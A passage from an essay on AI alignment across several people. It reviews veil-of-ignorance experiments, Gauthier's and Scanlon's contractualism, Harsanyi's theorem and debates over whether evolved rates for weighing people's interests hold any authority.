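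In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6, enough to turn an even split into 72 to 28. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, where the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results only as charts. A principle's wording may therefore matter as much as the veil.

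The researchers then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again for a hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their position. Among people who had chosen the biggest harvest behind the veil and now had a reason to switch, 29 per cent kept their choice.

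This resembles Binmore's argument that at place 8 in the meeting game, whoever turned out to be Eve would want to toss the coin again. As he would expect, the more equal option held up better once people knew who they were.

Participants faced a much easier choice than most real ones, because every tree was worth the same bonus to everybody and they could tell who was worst off by counting trees. An AI choosing whether to prioritize a patient in constant pain or one who will die young has to compare the two people to decide who is worse off. The participants also lived in the United Kingdom and had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can't settle which principle is right, but they think a choice has more authority if people still endorse it on reflection.

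They also hope that principles will avoid the conflicts that arise when an AI learns from separate judgments. But *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) reports that in a substantial portion of the data from people comparing a model's answers, the principles either conflict or don't favour any answer. Someone who agrees that an AI should help the worst-off may still have to decide how much everyone else should give up to help them a little.

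### Imagined agreements and good assistants

An AI might work out what people would agree to if they could negotiate, instead of asking for judgments. Le Pargneux reviews evidence that people sometimes reason this way themselves. According to one account, resource-rational contractualism, people would ideally actually negotiate, but negotiating everything would take far too long. They therefore imagine the negotiation, or save even more effort by following a rule that usually leads to a similar result.

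Mira and Tom might imagine agreeing on who cleans this Saturday, on a general rule about chores, or on how much weight each person's welfare should have across many decisions. The last of these would be a comparison rate.

The philosophical theories of agreement that Le Pargneux describes also involve comparisons. Thomas Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether a rejection is reasonable often depends on how much people gain or lose, so we have to compare Mira's complaint with Tom's.

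David Gauthier originally proposed that bargainers should make the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is how far they fall short of their best outcome, as a fraction of what they could have gained. In the meeting game, if we count only the places that both prefer to missing each other, Adam could gain at most 40 and Eve at most 34.

| Place | Adam's concession | Eve's concession | Larger of the two |
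|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 18% | 55% |
| 6 | 40% | 29% | **40%** |
| 7 | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| 8 | 10% | 53% | 53% |

Gauthier's rule leads to place 6, whereas the Nash bargaining solution leads to place 7. Stretching either person's scale makes no difference, because the percentages stay the same. But under Gauthier's rule, giving up 41 per cent counts as worse than giving up 40 per cent, whoever does it and however much the loss matters to them. The rule uses the 0-to-1 scoring again, with missing each other scored as 0.

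In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying resource-rational contractualism for AI so that it centres on impartial deliberation. The outcome would then presumably no longer depend on Mira's lease, but impartial people would still need some way to compare her interests with Tom's.

Some other proposals start from what an AI owes to the people it affects. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that neither following human intentions nor being helpful, honest and harmless gives an AI enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that both aims have the wrong kind of justification. They would rather have AI systems treat people's claims fairly. An assistant can't work out who should clean just by trying to be helpful to both Mira and Tom. Treating their claims fairly is a better aim, but the assistant still needs to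 determine how strong each claim is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning an AI with the standards of its role. A good assistant respects the user's values without trying to run their life, and refuses to help them harm other people. This works best with one user. They concede that it is far less obvious what it means to assist several people whose values conflict, and for such cases they prefer norms that people could mutually agree on.

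One of its examples is an AI that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might want this, but the paper suggests that copyright holders could have a veto. A veto avoids adding up everyone's enjoyment, but it lets one owner's objection outweigh the disappointment of any number of readers. Somebody also has to decide who gets a veto, because if Mira and Tom could each veto cleaning the bathroom, it would stay dirty.

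*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that when people judge whether an AI's answers are harmful, those most affected could be given more say, or all the weight could even go to whoever objects most strongly. To do either, an AI has to compare how strongly people are affected or object. The paper does not deny that such comparisons are possible, but holds that they need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

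According to a well-known theorem of Harsanyi's, if everyone's choices are consistent, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the AI always prefers what everybody prefers, the AI must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't establish which rates the AI should use to compare people's interests. Harsanyi needed a separate argument, based on the veil of ignorance, to make the weights equal.

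### The case for keeping evolved rates

A defender of evolved rates can argue that the alternatives have similar origins. Binmore thinks Rawls's original position appeals to people because it resembles the procedure they already use to settle small disputes. If he is right, Weidinger's participants were using an evolved sense of fairness when they chose to help the worst-off. Majority voting, respect for promises and the idea that everyone counts equally probably also owe much of their appeal to how we evolved and grew up.

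Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that cast doubt on our values because they evolved. They consider these among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing our values, and think the arguments raise difficulties even for stating what an AI should align with. A critic who rejects the 3 to 1 rate only because it evolved may have to reject the reasons for preferring 1 to 1 as well.

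The defender can add that equal weights are also somebody's choice, as the flood fund showed, and that people have at least lived with the evolved rate, unlike a number a developer has just picked. They know roughly what the evolved rate leads to and have found ways around its worst results.

I think this defence succeeds against anyone who claims to have a neutral alternative, but it weakens as we learn more about where a particular rate came from. If elders count for three because they used to own the land, we have a specific reason to doubt that rate which doesn't apply to every other evolved moral idea. People can also use some evolved ideas to criticise other evolved ideas. Someone in the ancient city could have asked the citizens whether they would accept the 10 to 1 rate if they might turn out to be slaves. The citizens could have understood the question, even though many would have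 dismissed it.

Long use is also not enough to show that a rate has authority. The citizens lived with their rate for generations, and it suited them well, but the slaves who lived under it had little choice.

Binmore would not expect any of this to produce an authority that settles the matter. He thinks people who want a different society can change it if enough of them are close to power, and that they need no further justification. For most of history, reformers needed many allies, but a developer who wanted to replace an AI's rate of 3 to 1 with 1 to 1, or with 5 to 1, might only have to edit a file.
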